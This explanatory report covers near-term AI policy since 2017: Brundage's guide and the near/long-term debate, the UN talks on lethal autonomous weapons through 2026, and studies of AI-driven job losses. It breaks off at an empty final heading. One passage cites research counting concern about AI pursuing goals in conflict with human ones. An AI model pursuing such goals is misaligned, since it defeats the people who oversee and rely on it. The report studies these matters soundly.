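# Near-term AI policy since 2017: autonomous weapons, employment, liability and privacy

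## The 2017 guide and its short-term issues

Near-term AI policy deals with the problems that artificial intelligence already causes, rather than those that far more capable machines would bring. It covers how far an army may let a weapon choose its targets, what governments should do for people whose work is taken over by machines, who pays when a driverless car injures someone, and what companies and the police may do with personal data (information about an identifiable person). Governments make only some of these decisions, while others fall to employers, insurers, courts and the firms that build AI systems.

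Much of the difficulty comes from autonomous systems, which are machines that carry out a task without a person directing each step. A person still chooses the task. For example, a passenger gives a driverless car its destination, and the car determines when to brake and change lanes. Autonomy also comes in degrees. A drone may need a pilot throughout its flight, only at take-off, or not at all. The more steps a machine takes alone, the harder it is to say who caused a harm. It could be the designer, the owner or whoever sent the machine out, and perhaps none of them chose the particular act that led to it.

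Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017) separates near-term from long-term problems. Brundage was then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit, published the guide on 7 June 2017 for readers who were considering entering the field and wanted to know what to study and where to apply. Brundage later led the policy research and "AGI readiness" teams at OpenAI, according to *Miles Brundage*, a profile by the think tank IFP. In January 2026, he launched an institute that campaigns for independent safety audits of the leading AI developers (Fortune, 2026).

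80,000 Hours has edited the guide since 2017. It now opens with a notice that the content is probably out of date, and its reading list includes an item from 2022. This report quotes the current wording, which may differ in places from the original. The two central definitions have not changed since at least early 2020, when the Oxford and Cambridge researchers Prunkl and Whittlestone quoted them in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*.

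### What Brundage counted as short-term

Brundage uses "short-term AI policy" to mean "issues society is grappling with today". His four examples are liability for driverless cars, "relatively small-scale worker displacement", algorithmic bias and increasingly automated surveillance. Displacement here means losing work or pay because a machine has taken over tasks, and algorithmic bias is the tendency of some automated decisions to treat one group of people worse than another. Long-term AI policy covers issues that arise only, or to a much greater extent, when AI is much more advanced, particularly if progress is fast. His examples are the safety risks of human-level or superintelligent AI and the instability it could cause between states.

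Privacy comes up through surveillance and is not itself named among the four. 80,000 Hours published Robert Wiblin's interview *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (2017) a day before the guide's date. In it, Brundage spoke of the large stores of data that corporations hold on people, and of opaque algorithms that inform loan and court decisions. He also raised the danger that authoritarian states would use AI for oppression, and he thought it often unclear whether states or companies were the bigger worry.

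Autonomous weapons are not among the four examples either. Brundage put them in a separate list of questions for researchers, which he presented as running from the near term to the long term. His classification was loose, though, because in discussing jobs he placed weapons work under short-term policy practice, with the US National Security Council, UN disarmament bodies and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots among the possible employers.

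On weapons, Brundage first asks what kinds people might build and how they would use them, whether for air support, house-to-house fighting, reconnaissance, watching occupied territory or assassinations. He then asks how the benefits compare with the dangers. More capable weapons might strike more precisely, kill fewer civilians and put fewer soldiers at risk. They might also set off arms races, malfunction, be misused or make it easier to enter a war. He asks separately about weapons cheap enough for private citizens to obtain, and what regulation could prevent that. He told Wiblin that the armed group ISIS was already turning consumer drones into weapons, though with little or no autonomy.

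His remaining questions are about controlling autonomous weapons. He wanted researchers to study how governments had dealt with nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and landmines, and to find plausible ways of limiting autonomous ones. He did not assume that limits were a good idea, because a restriction might drive development underground or hand it to less responsible parties. Diplomats have had to face the same objection in the UN talks on such weapons.

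### Claims that time can test

Brundage estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy was specifically about highly capable systems that might exist in the future, compared with a larger and faster-growing body of work on topics such as driverless cars and drones. He gave no count to support the figure. The estimate mattered to his advice because it made long-term policy look neglected, and so a field where one more person could do more good.

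He also thought that most decisions about "near-term narrow AI systems", which are built for limited tasks, were unlikely to have extremely long-lasting effects "in and of themselves". A law on driverless cars that matters little on its own could still set the pattern for later laws on more powerful machines. Brundage allowed for such indirect effects, and expected near-term work to give people experience they could use later. He thought some of the same policy frameworks and tools might serve both near-term and long-term problems. He added that people who work on an existing problem can be surer that it is real.

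The 2017 guide suggested that the most severe economic effects of AI might take longer to arrive than the safety problems. If so, some of the harm to jobs, usually treated as a near-term issue, would come after problems classed as long-term. The guide also predicted that it would be years before carrying out long-term policy, as opposed to researching it, became especially critical.

Brundage called the distinction "not very solid". Besides the possible reversal between economics and safety, he noted that advanced AI might come sooner than many people expected, and that experts disagreed widely about when. He kept the distinction as a preliminary one because it matched a common view at the time, that human-level AI was unlikely very soon but would transform society if it came. The distinction therefore depends on a forecast, and much of the reason for drawing the line there disappears once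 human-level AI no longer looks remote.

### The dispute over the split

By 2018, AI experts were also divided over whether to focus on near-term or long-term problems. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described "presentist" and "futurist" factions, each calling for attention to its own subject, and proposed that they reconcile based on their shared interest in AI.

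Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) went further in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, calling the supposed disconnection between the two sets of issues a mistake. They argued that people who care about the distant future should attend to present policy, because the research directions, rules and collaborations that take shape now could significantly affect later outcomes. They added that people who care about present harms could use the other group's work on forecasting and contingencies.

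Prunkl and Whittlestone make a more fundamental criticism, which concerns the definitions themselves. Brundage defines short-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how capable the AI is. Those are different scales, so one problem can satisfy both definitions, as automated surveillance and autonomous weapons do. Societies were grappling with automated surveillance in 2017, and more advanced AI would make it far more intrusive.

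Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the single line with four dimensions. Capabilities range from current AI systems to much more advanced ones, and impacts range from immediate effects on society to effects far in the future. Certainty is how well people understand the problem, and extremity is how large the harm might be. Each dimension is a spectrum, and a researcher can take any position on each. They argue that collapsing the dimensions into one leads people to overlook the lasting effects of existing systems. For example, current algorithms could permanently entrench inequality, and applications that need large amounts of data are changing what people regard as private.

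Prunkl and Whittlestone also show how the two camps misunderstand each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that such AI could threaten humanity's existence. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement, which the labels had hidden, was about how important and how tractable the problem is today.

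Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, were more concerned with how the quarrel affects policy. They warned that policymakers may see a divided field as a collection of interest groups, and that the division may waste the period in which AI law is still easy to shape. In nanotechnology, they noted, a public dispute in 2003 between K. Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley turned into caricature, whereas scientists who worked together against anti-ballistic missile systems helped prepare for the 1972 treaty that limited them. Three or four historical cases cannot prove much about AI, and Stix and Maas claim only that fragmentation "may have" done harm. Their stronger point is that surveillance, job automation and military AI, all nominally near-term issues, are likely to become more disruptive as capabilities grow.

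Stix and Maas took their remedy from constitutional law. It is the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on their reasons for it. This suits cases where the underlying disagreement looks intractable and the practical need is urgent. For example, one campaigner might want rules on military AI to protect civilians now, and another because of what much more advanced weapons could do later, but both can back the same text. Stix and Maas named military AI as an area where such cooperation had already gone on for years. They acknowledged that the parties may discover the limits of their agreement too late, and that a hasty bargain can cut short a debate that would have led both to a better policy. An agreement only on something like "responsible development" may also be too vague for a regulator to apply.

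There is still a case for separating short-term from long-term issues, and even critics of the split accept part of it. Stix and Maas do not want the two communities to merge, because some projects matter to only one of them and variety is healthy for a field. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that priorities really differ, because the best-understood problems are seldom the most extreme. Brundage's readers were choosing careers, and a rough sorting helped them. The kinds of evidence also differ, since a court can examine the record of a car crash but nobody can yet inspect a superintelligent machine. The distinction works reasonably well as a guide to what people can study and regulate now, but poorly as a guide to how long the consequences will last.

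### Does one set of issues crowd out the other?

Some critics argue that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harm, and that this benefits the industry. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in 1953. The cigarette makers responded to unwelcome findings by calling for more research, and he argues that AI companies similarly flood the debate with potential future risks.

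In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analysed each premise of this "Distraction Argument". The first premise is that talk of existential risk, which they treated mainly as the risk of human extinction, raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate, helps companies frame that debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. The second is that these effects distract from present harm. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

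Swoboda and colleagues found little support. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. Among politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They concede that some trade-offs are real, such as whether to spend effort cleaning biased training data. Their examples of laws on present harms show that attention to those harms survived, but they do not dwell on the fact that such examples cannot show how much attention there would have been otherwise.

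Experiments can make that missing comparison, at least for public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They assigned people to read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes and, in the second and third studies, how likely those outcomes were and how great their impact would be.

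As expected, the existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Its perceived capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points in the first study and showed no reliable change in the third. The second study gave some sign of distraction, as people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce this result and found a rise of 0.11 points, well within chance. Participants in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

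That is fairly good evidence against the simple idea that readers can worry about only one danger at a time. However, the experiments tested a single exposure to a handful of headlines, and the charge is mostly about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the experiments do not show what happens to agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

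There is less evidence on institutions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied researchers. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics, fields that roughly correspond to the long-term and near-term camps. By keyword, 44.6% of the papers were purely about safety, 45.9% purely about ethics, and 9.5% mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category. Of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were connected within five links, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

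The camps do keep somewhat apart, though perhaps less than the headline figure suggests, since 51% of the authors in that network had a mixed record. This separation doesn't show that one field is crowding out the other, because both can grow even if their researchers ignore each other. The near-even split in papers also doesn't refute Brundage's estimate of under 10%, because papers at machine-learning conferences are not policy work and many safety papers study existing models.

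Counts of what journalists and legislators discuss are more direct evidence of whether fear of runaway AI draws attention away from present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news coverage around the world, found existential risks in 7.24% of the articles it sampled, privacy in 13.6%, and discrimination and bias in 13.0%. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by AI committees in US states with research on how people interact with computers. Misinformation came up in 44% of the committee reports and 46% of the papers. AI that pursues its own goals, or goals in conflict with human ones, came up in 48% of the papers but in none of the reports, so these reports give no sign that fear of runaway AI has distracted legislators from present harms.

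## Agreeing limits on autonomous weapons

Diplomats were discussing autonomous weapons three years before Brundage asked how governments might limit them. They have done so mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties restrict particular weapons through separate protocols. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the parties authorised informal expert meetings in 2013. The first took place in 2014. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017, and the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019. At the 2021 review conference, the Red Cross and campaigners pressed for treaty negotiations, but the parties agreed only to continue their discussions, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021).

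In 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task, which was to draft by consensus a "set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The experts could therefore write the contents of an agreement before anyone decided whether it would be a treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* said this gave only an illusion of progress. The mandate did let governments that opposed a treaty take part in the drafting, but it left the hardest choice until last.

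Negotiators have to define autonomous weapons, decide what to ban and what to restrict, and specify what human control requires. The forum, voting rule and legal form then determine whether the wording binds anyone.

### Defining the weapon

From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft that delegates called the rolling text. The 18 December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technology able to identify a target, select it and engage it with no human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator sets the target's parameters, or if someone uses it only to damage objects or cause injury.

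In the last week of talks, some delegations wanted the definition to depend on a system's intended purpose or primary function. The group settled on capability instead, according to the chair in a machine-generated United Nations transcript. Many weapons have several modes, so under a purpose test a manufacturer could have described a drone as remotely piloted and treated its autonomous mode as an extra.

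A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an operator enters "mobile air-defence radars" as the target type, marks out an area ten kilometres square and launches the munition. It then finds a radar and attacks without further human approval. The draft covers this weapon because the munition selects the specific radar, while the operator specifies only the type of target. In den Bosch confirmed that reading in September 2026, but distinguished it from cases where the attack's planners have themselves identified a particular formation. A munition that only follows a convoy chosen by the operator may therefore fall outside the definition.

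Software that recommends targets to a person also falls outside the draft. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the US military used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in its 2026 war on Iran, and treats this as part of a wider use of AI in targeting. If a model proposes a target and an officer decides whether to attack it, a human has intervened in selecting and engaging it, even if the officer approves the suggestion within seconds. Under the draft, states should guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but only for LAWS. An army could therefore exercise less judgement over a long list of computer-generated targets than over one carefully planned loitering munition, yet only the munition would come under the draft.

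### Separating bans from restrictions

The December text combines a few prohibitions with restrictions on everything else. It prohibits using LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict. It also prohibits attacks on civilians and any use whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires. States must not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer systems incapable of lawful use, apart from the minimum needed for training and countermeasures.

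Most of this applies existing law to a new kind of weapon. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for two rules that go further. The first would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

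The ICRC's second rule would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, and can lose that status before the weapon arrives. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to ordinary service. The December text contained a limit to "military objects", but the draft the chair circulated in July 2026 did not. Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), also called for a ban on weapons that target people, though it was willing to leave that to later negotiations.

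### What human control requires

The December text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures for achieving it. For the loitering munition, they would work as follows:

- Someone in a responsible chain of command assesses whether the attack is lawful, with regard to how the munition identifies, selects and engages targets.
- The operator limits the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Here that might mean radars, two hours, the ten-kilometre square and a single strike.
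- The munition cannot significantly change its own mission, for example by learning in flight to attack lorries as well.
- An operator can deactivate it in time, or it has a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.
- It stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

These are measures that states "should" take, and none sets a numerical limit. An operator could choose a much larger area and a flight of many hours, as long as the effects remained adequately foreseeable. Foreseeability becomes harder to establish as time passes, because civilians may move into the area after the last human check.

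Delegates disagreed about how much control the law already requires. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) includes a machine-made transcript of one exchange from the final week. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to give effect to their judgement throughout an operation. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, leaving a person no time to intervene usefully. Israel had opposed the phrase "human judgement and control" because readers might take it to mean continuous supervision, and it supported the chair's change to "control and human judgement". Britain also preferred the new order, arguing that control by a human is only one of the controls a lawful operation may need.

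The ICRC's position was more permissive than its public campaign might suggest. It told delegates that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a particular attack. Singapore's air-defence system could meet that requirement if its operators had set suitable limits beforehand. The sharper disagreement was over whether the listed measures are compulsory. The ICRC regarded them as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, while Canada did not consider them existing or cumulative obligations. Varella reports that at the March session the United States had rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

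### What the September 2026 report left out

The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026, after the chair had proposed stopping the clock. The report keeps a characterisation of LAWS, the requirement for control and human judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law. According to Human Rights Watch, it no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organisation says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

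Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version refers only to international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered international law as a whole. When In den Bosch presented the report the following week, he described the control requirement a little more broadly, referring to the international law that applies in armed conflict, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Either wording gives less support than the earlier drafts did to arguments from human rights law, which the ICRC considers important if police forces ever acquire such weapons.

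The deleted requirement that systems be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable was in the July draft but not in the December text. The deleted references to ethics and to design and development were already in the December text, so removing them was a retreat from that text as well.

The chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing and stockpiling. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text. Human Rights Watch had argued on 1 September that anything weaker than the existing draft would undo the group's progress, but after the session it judged the weaker report a sufficient basis for negotiations. Supporters of a treaty had little alternative to accepting the report,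 since rejecting it would have left the review conference with no agreed text.

Traceability matters most when something goes wrong. Under the December text, responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and states must ensure that individuals are accountable and investigate incidents that may have broken the law. If the loitering munition hit an ambulance, investigators would need to know what the operator entered, what the sensors recorded and whether the software behaved as it had in testing. A commander who sent the munition over a crowded road could be held accountable for that decision. If the cause was a fault that nobody could have foreseen, there may be no individual to convict, although the state may still be responsible. Panama's delegate insisted on human control partly because, without it, a court might be unable to determine who was legally responsible for a war crime.

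### The forum and the voting rule

By 4 September, Automated Decision Research had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the group's text. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, or about 55% of the 128. Their support was for drafts from between May 2025 and the start of the last session, not for the shorter report that session produced. Seventy parties would have been enough to start negotiations by simple majority, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a single party could block them.

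A single state can also delay talks through procedure. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules for the CCW's annual meeting unless the other states restricted observers' participation, and the meeting went ahead informally, according to Varella (2024) in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*. Two years later, Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the review conference to cancel some formal meetings.

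The consensus rule helps keep the main military powers involved. The Russian Foreign Ministry calls the CCW the only optimal forum, partly because the GGE includes all the key states that research and use these weapons. Britain and China also want the talks to continue there. Opponents of a treaty benefit from a forum where they hold a veto, but rules accepted by Russia and the United States would cover far more of the world's autonomous weapons than rules adopted without them.

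The UN General Assembly works by majority vote, and support there is much wider. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But such resolutions do not bind states, and the previous year's resolution referred the matter back to Geneva, calling on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

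### The legal form

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in Chronicle.lu.

The parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. The conference's Swiss president told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The parties left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. It could become a protocol, which would bind the states that joined it, or a political declaration, which would not. The parties now have an agreed goal and a timetable, which they did not have after 2021,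 but they still have the same veto.

The parties interpret even the wording they have agreed on differently. Before the September report was final, Turkey stated for the record that "must" in the text only reflects obligations a state already has, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Austria regards the same text as the basis for a protocol. This is the kind of incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas recommended, and, as they warned, the parties may discover its limits too late.

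The argument over legal form reflects a disagreement about whether new law is necessary. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that it had seen no convincing case for further bans. It accepted human control but wanted each state to choose its own methods. It also argued that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm in war.

Delegations agreed that existing law applies, as the December draft states outright. It is much less clear what the law requires. Delegates spent days disputing whether people must control a weapon, its effects, or something less definite. Russia's proposal would let each government decide for itself, but Austria warned that many national interpretations could undermine the law. The ICRC's position is close to Russia's in one respect, because it derives the duty to control a weapon's effects from existing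 rules. But the ICRC would still write down the practical measures and add new rules where it thinks the present ones leave too much risk.

Russia's claim about reducing harm is plausible for some uses. An interceptor that destroys an incoming missile may save lives, and a munition that recognises a radar may do less damage than an artillery barrage. But Russia's statement included no evidence of how often this happens, and distinguishing a fighting soldier from a surrendering one is much harder than recognising a missile or a radar. The possible benefits are therefore a reason to avoid a total ban, but only a weak argument against the ICRC's proposal, which would still permit autonomous attacks on radars and tanks.

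### A treaty outside the CCW

Supporters of binding rules could negotiate among themselves outside the CCW. UNA-UK, a British group that supports the UN, considered this the only way forward after the 2021 conference, and Reuters reported that some observers and former military officials recommended that states be ready to do so in 2026. There are two precedents. States dissatisfied with the CCW's rules on landmines agreed on a ban outside it in 1997, and others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

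Those treaties changed what their members could stockpile and use, and campaigners hoped that the stigma would influence other countries too. But members may reconsider when a powerful neighbour stays out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Autonomous weapons would probably strain a treaty more, because an inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but a software update can let a piloted drone choose its own targets. Brundage's worry that restrictions might leave development to less responsible parties also applies to an agreement that the leading developers refuse to sign.

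A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could include larger states. France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan were among the states that said they were ready to negotiate in a United Nations (2025) working paper. But they were offering to negotiate within the CCW, and some may be reluctant to accept limits that Russia and the United States do not share. The two-year mandate gives them a reason to wait until 2028, and that delay may leave a treaty's supporters less time to shape the technology.

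### Limits without a treaty

Armies are already adopting autonomous weapons while states negotiate limits. Ahead of the conference, the ICRC described these weapons as "already a reality" in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. In November 2026, Reuters reported growing alarm over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. These accounts show that the concern is current, but they give little evidence of how often a machine has chosen a target alone. Outsiders can rarely tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person approved its final attack.

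For now, the limits come mostly from national policy and contracts. The main US policy is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, and the department can revise it without asking any other government.

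Early in 2026 the department came into conflict with Anthropic over the company's terms, which prohibited the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight and for mass domestic surveillance. Varella reports that the department pressed Anthropic to change them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that adequate oversight did not yet exist. The surveillance clause raised a separate issue because it concerned the government's power over its own population rather than conduct in war.

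When Anthropic refused, the government designated it a "supply chain risk". In mid-March the military was still using Claude, and reportedly planned to continue until it had phased the model out. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the designation. The contract reportedly bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The strength of that restriction depends on the law and the department's own policy, and Directive 3000.09 refers to judgement rather than control.

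## Measuring job losses and choosing a response

A government can help people who lose work to machines without other governments' agreement, but it first has to find out how many people are affected. Before recommending a response, an analyst has to estimate what machines could do, observe what has happened to workers and determine the cause. In public debate, people often propose a response based on the estimate alone.

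Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a technology could do. It does not measure job losses, because an employer may dismiss an exposed worker, expect more output from them or give them other tasks. Reviews of the research can also combine measured losses with predicted ones. *AI & Jobs*, by the campaign group TechEquity, put 13 of 28 widely cited publications in one category for those finding that AI "is causing or will cause" significant displacement.

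### Forecasts by occupation and by task

The best-known forecast in 2017 came from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand with the help of machine-learning researchers, giving an occupation a 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They took nine scores for each occupation from a US government database, on measures such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that gives similar probabilities to similar cases, used the labels and scores to estimate the probability of computerisation for all 702 occupations in the data. Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability above 70% as high risk and counted everyone who worked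 in them towards the 47%.

The nine scores reflected Frey and Osborne's view, given in their *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, that the bottlenecks to automation would be creativity, social intelligence, and perception and manipulation.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different tasks. They used an international survey of individual workers' tasks to estimate how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with those tasks, then scored each person's job separately. They estimated that an average of 9% of jobs in 21 OECD countries were automatable, with 6% in Korea and 12% in Austria. The US figure was also 9%, according to OnLabor's *new oecd study finds lower job threat from robots*, so the choice of countries does not explain the gap between the two studies' estimates.

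Suppose a company employs 50 bookkeepers and 50 care workers. Experts decide that software could do bookkeeping but not care work, so 50% of the workforce is at high risk when counted by occupation. A survey shows that ten of the bookkeepers enter figures all day, while the other 40 spend half their time chasing payments and settling disputes with clients, which software could not do. If a job is at high risk only when software could do at least 70% of it, the count by task is ten jobs, or 10%. But if software does half the work of the other 40 bookkeepers, the company might still cut 20 of their jobs, even though none of the 40 is at high risk in the count by task. Or it might take on more clients and keep everyone.

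The earliest date in Frey and Osborne's forecast has passed without mass unemployment. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports a US unemployment rate of 4.0% in November 2026. This does not refute the forecast, which estimated what machines could do. The ranking of occupations is a better test. Frey and Osborne found that risk fell as pay and education rose, and they gave software developers a low probability. Exposure to language models largely follows the opposite pattern. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, report that graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Arntz and colleagues corrected how Frey and Osborne added up the risk but relied on the same judgements about what machines could do, so their 9% estimate has the same weakness.

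### Industrial robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, measured job losses after they had happened. They compared 722 US commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. For each industry, they multiplied its share of local employment by the number of robots it had added per thousand workers, then summed the results to get the area's exposure to robots. If a fifth of an area's workers made cars, and carmakers added ten robots per thousand workers, car-making would contribute two robots per thousand workers to the area's exposure.

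American firms might have bought robots because of conditions in their own areas, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to isolate the effect of better technology. They estimated that, nationally, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Employment and wages in the areas more exposed to robots had not followed different trends before 1990, and the result held after they allowed for Chinese imports and other technologies. The national estimates are less certain than the local comparison because they depend on a model of how areas trade with each other, which matters because, for example, cheaper cars benefit buyers in places that lost no jobs.

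### Layoffs and missing hires

Generative AI spread too quickly and too widely for such a clean comparison. The headline figures are little help, because slow job growth is not in itself a sign of automation. In November 2026 US employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. Job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, and the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that this was enough to stop unemployment rising with almost no net immigration (*U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026).

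Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). This measure looks more direct, but it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, and it depends on the reason an employer chooses to give. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, although AI's abilities did not fall sharply in between. Goldman expects larger displacement after 2027, according to Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. That would fit the 2017 guide's suggestion that the worst economic effects might come late.

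Payroll records can show whether firms are hiring fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from the payroll company ADP on a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to language models, then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths with people of the same age in the other three. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the other. This left the exposed group 19% smaller than if it had grown at the same rate as the other. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

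Firms were hiring fewer young workers for exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs were not leaving or losing them more often than before. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them, rather than to help them do it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. Interest rates had risen shortly before ChatGPT appeared, but there was still a gap of 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations after they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. Leaving out technology firms made little difference. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, but by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other work, and they kept falling.

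Education is harder to dismiss. Allowing for the proportion of graduates in each occupation halved the gap, from 18 points to 9. This adjustment corrects a real error if graduates had separate problems, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but it removes some of AI's effect if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Remote work is also in dispute. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that allowing for it considerably weakened the link with AI in data from online professional profiles and job postings, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the link when they applied a similar method to the payroll data.

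The result is also much weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the smaller figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. ADP's sample also contains few very small firms, where some young people may have found work instead. The study is good evidence of weaker junior hiring in office work, but the 19% should not be read as a national estimate.

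### Two Danish studies

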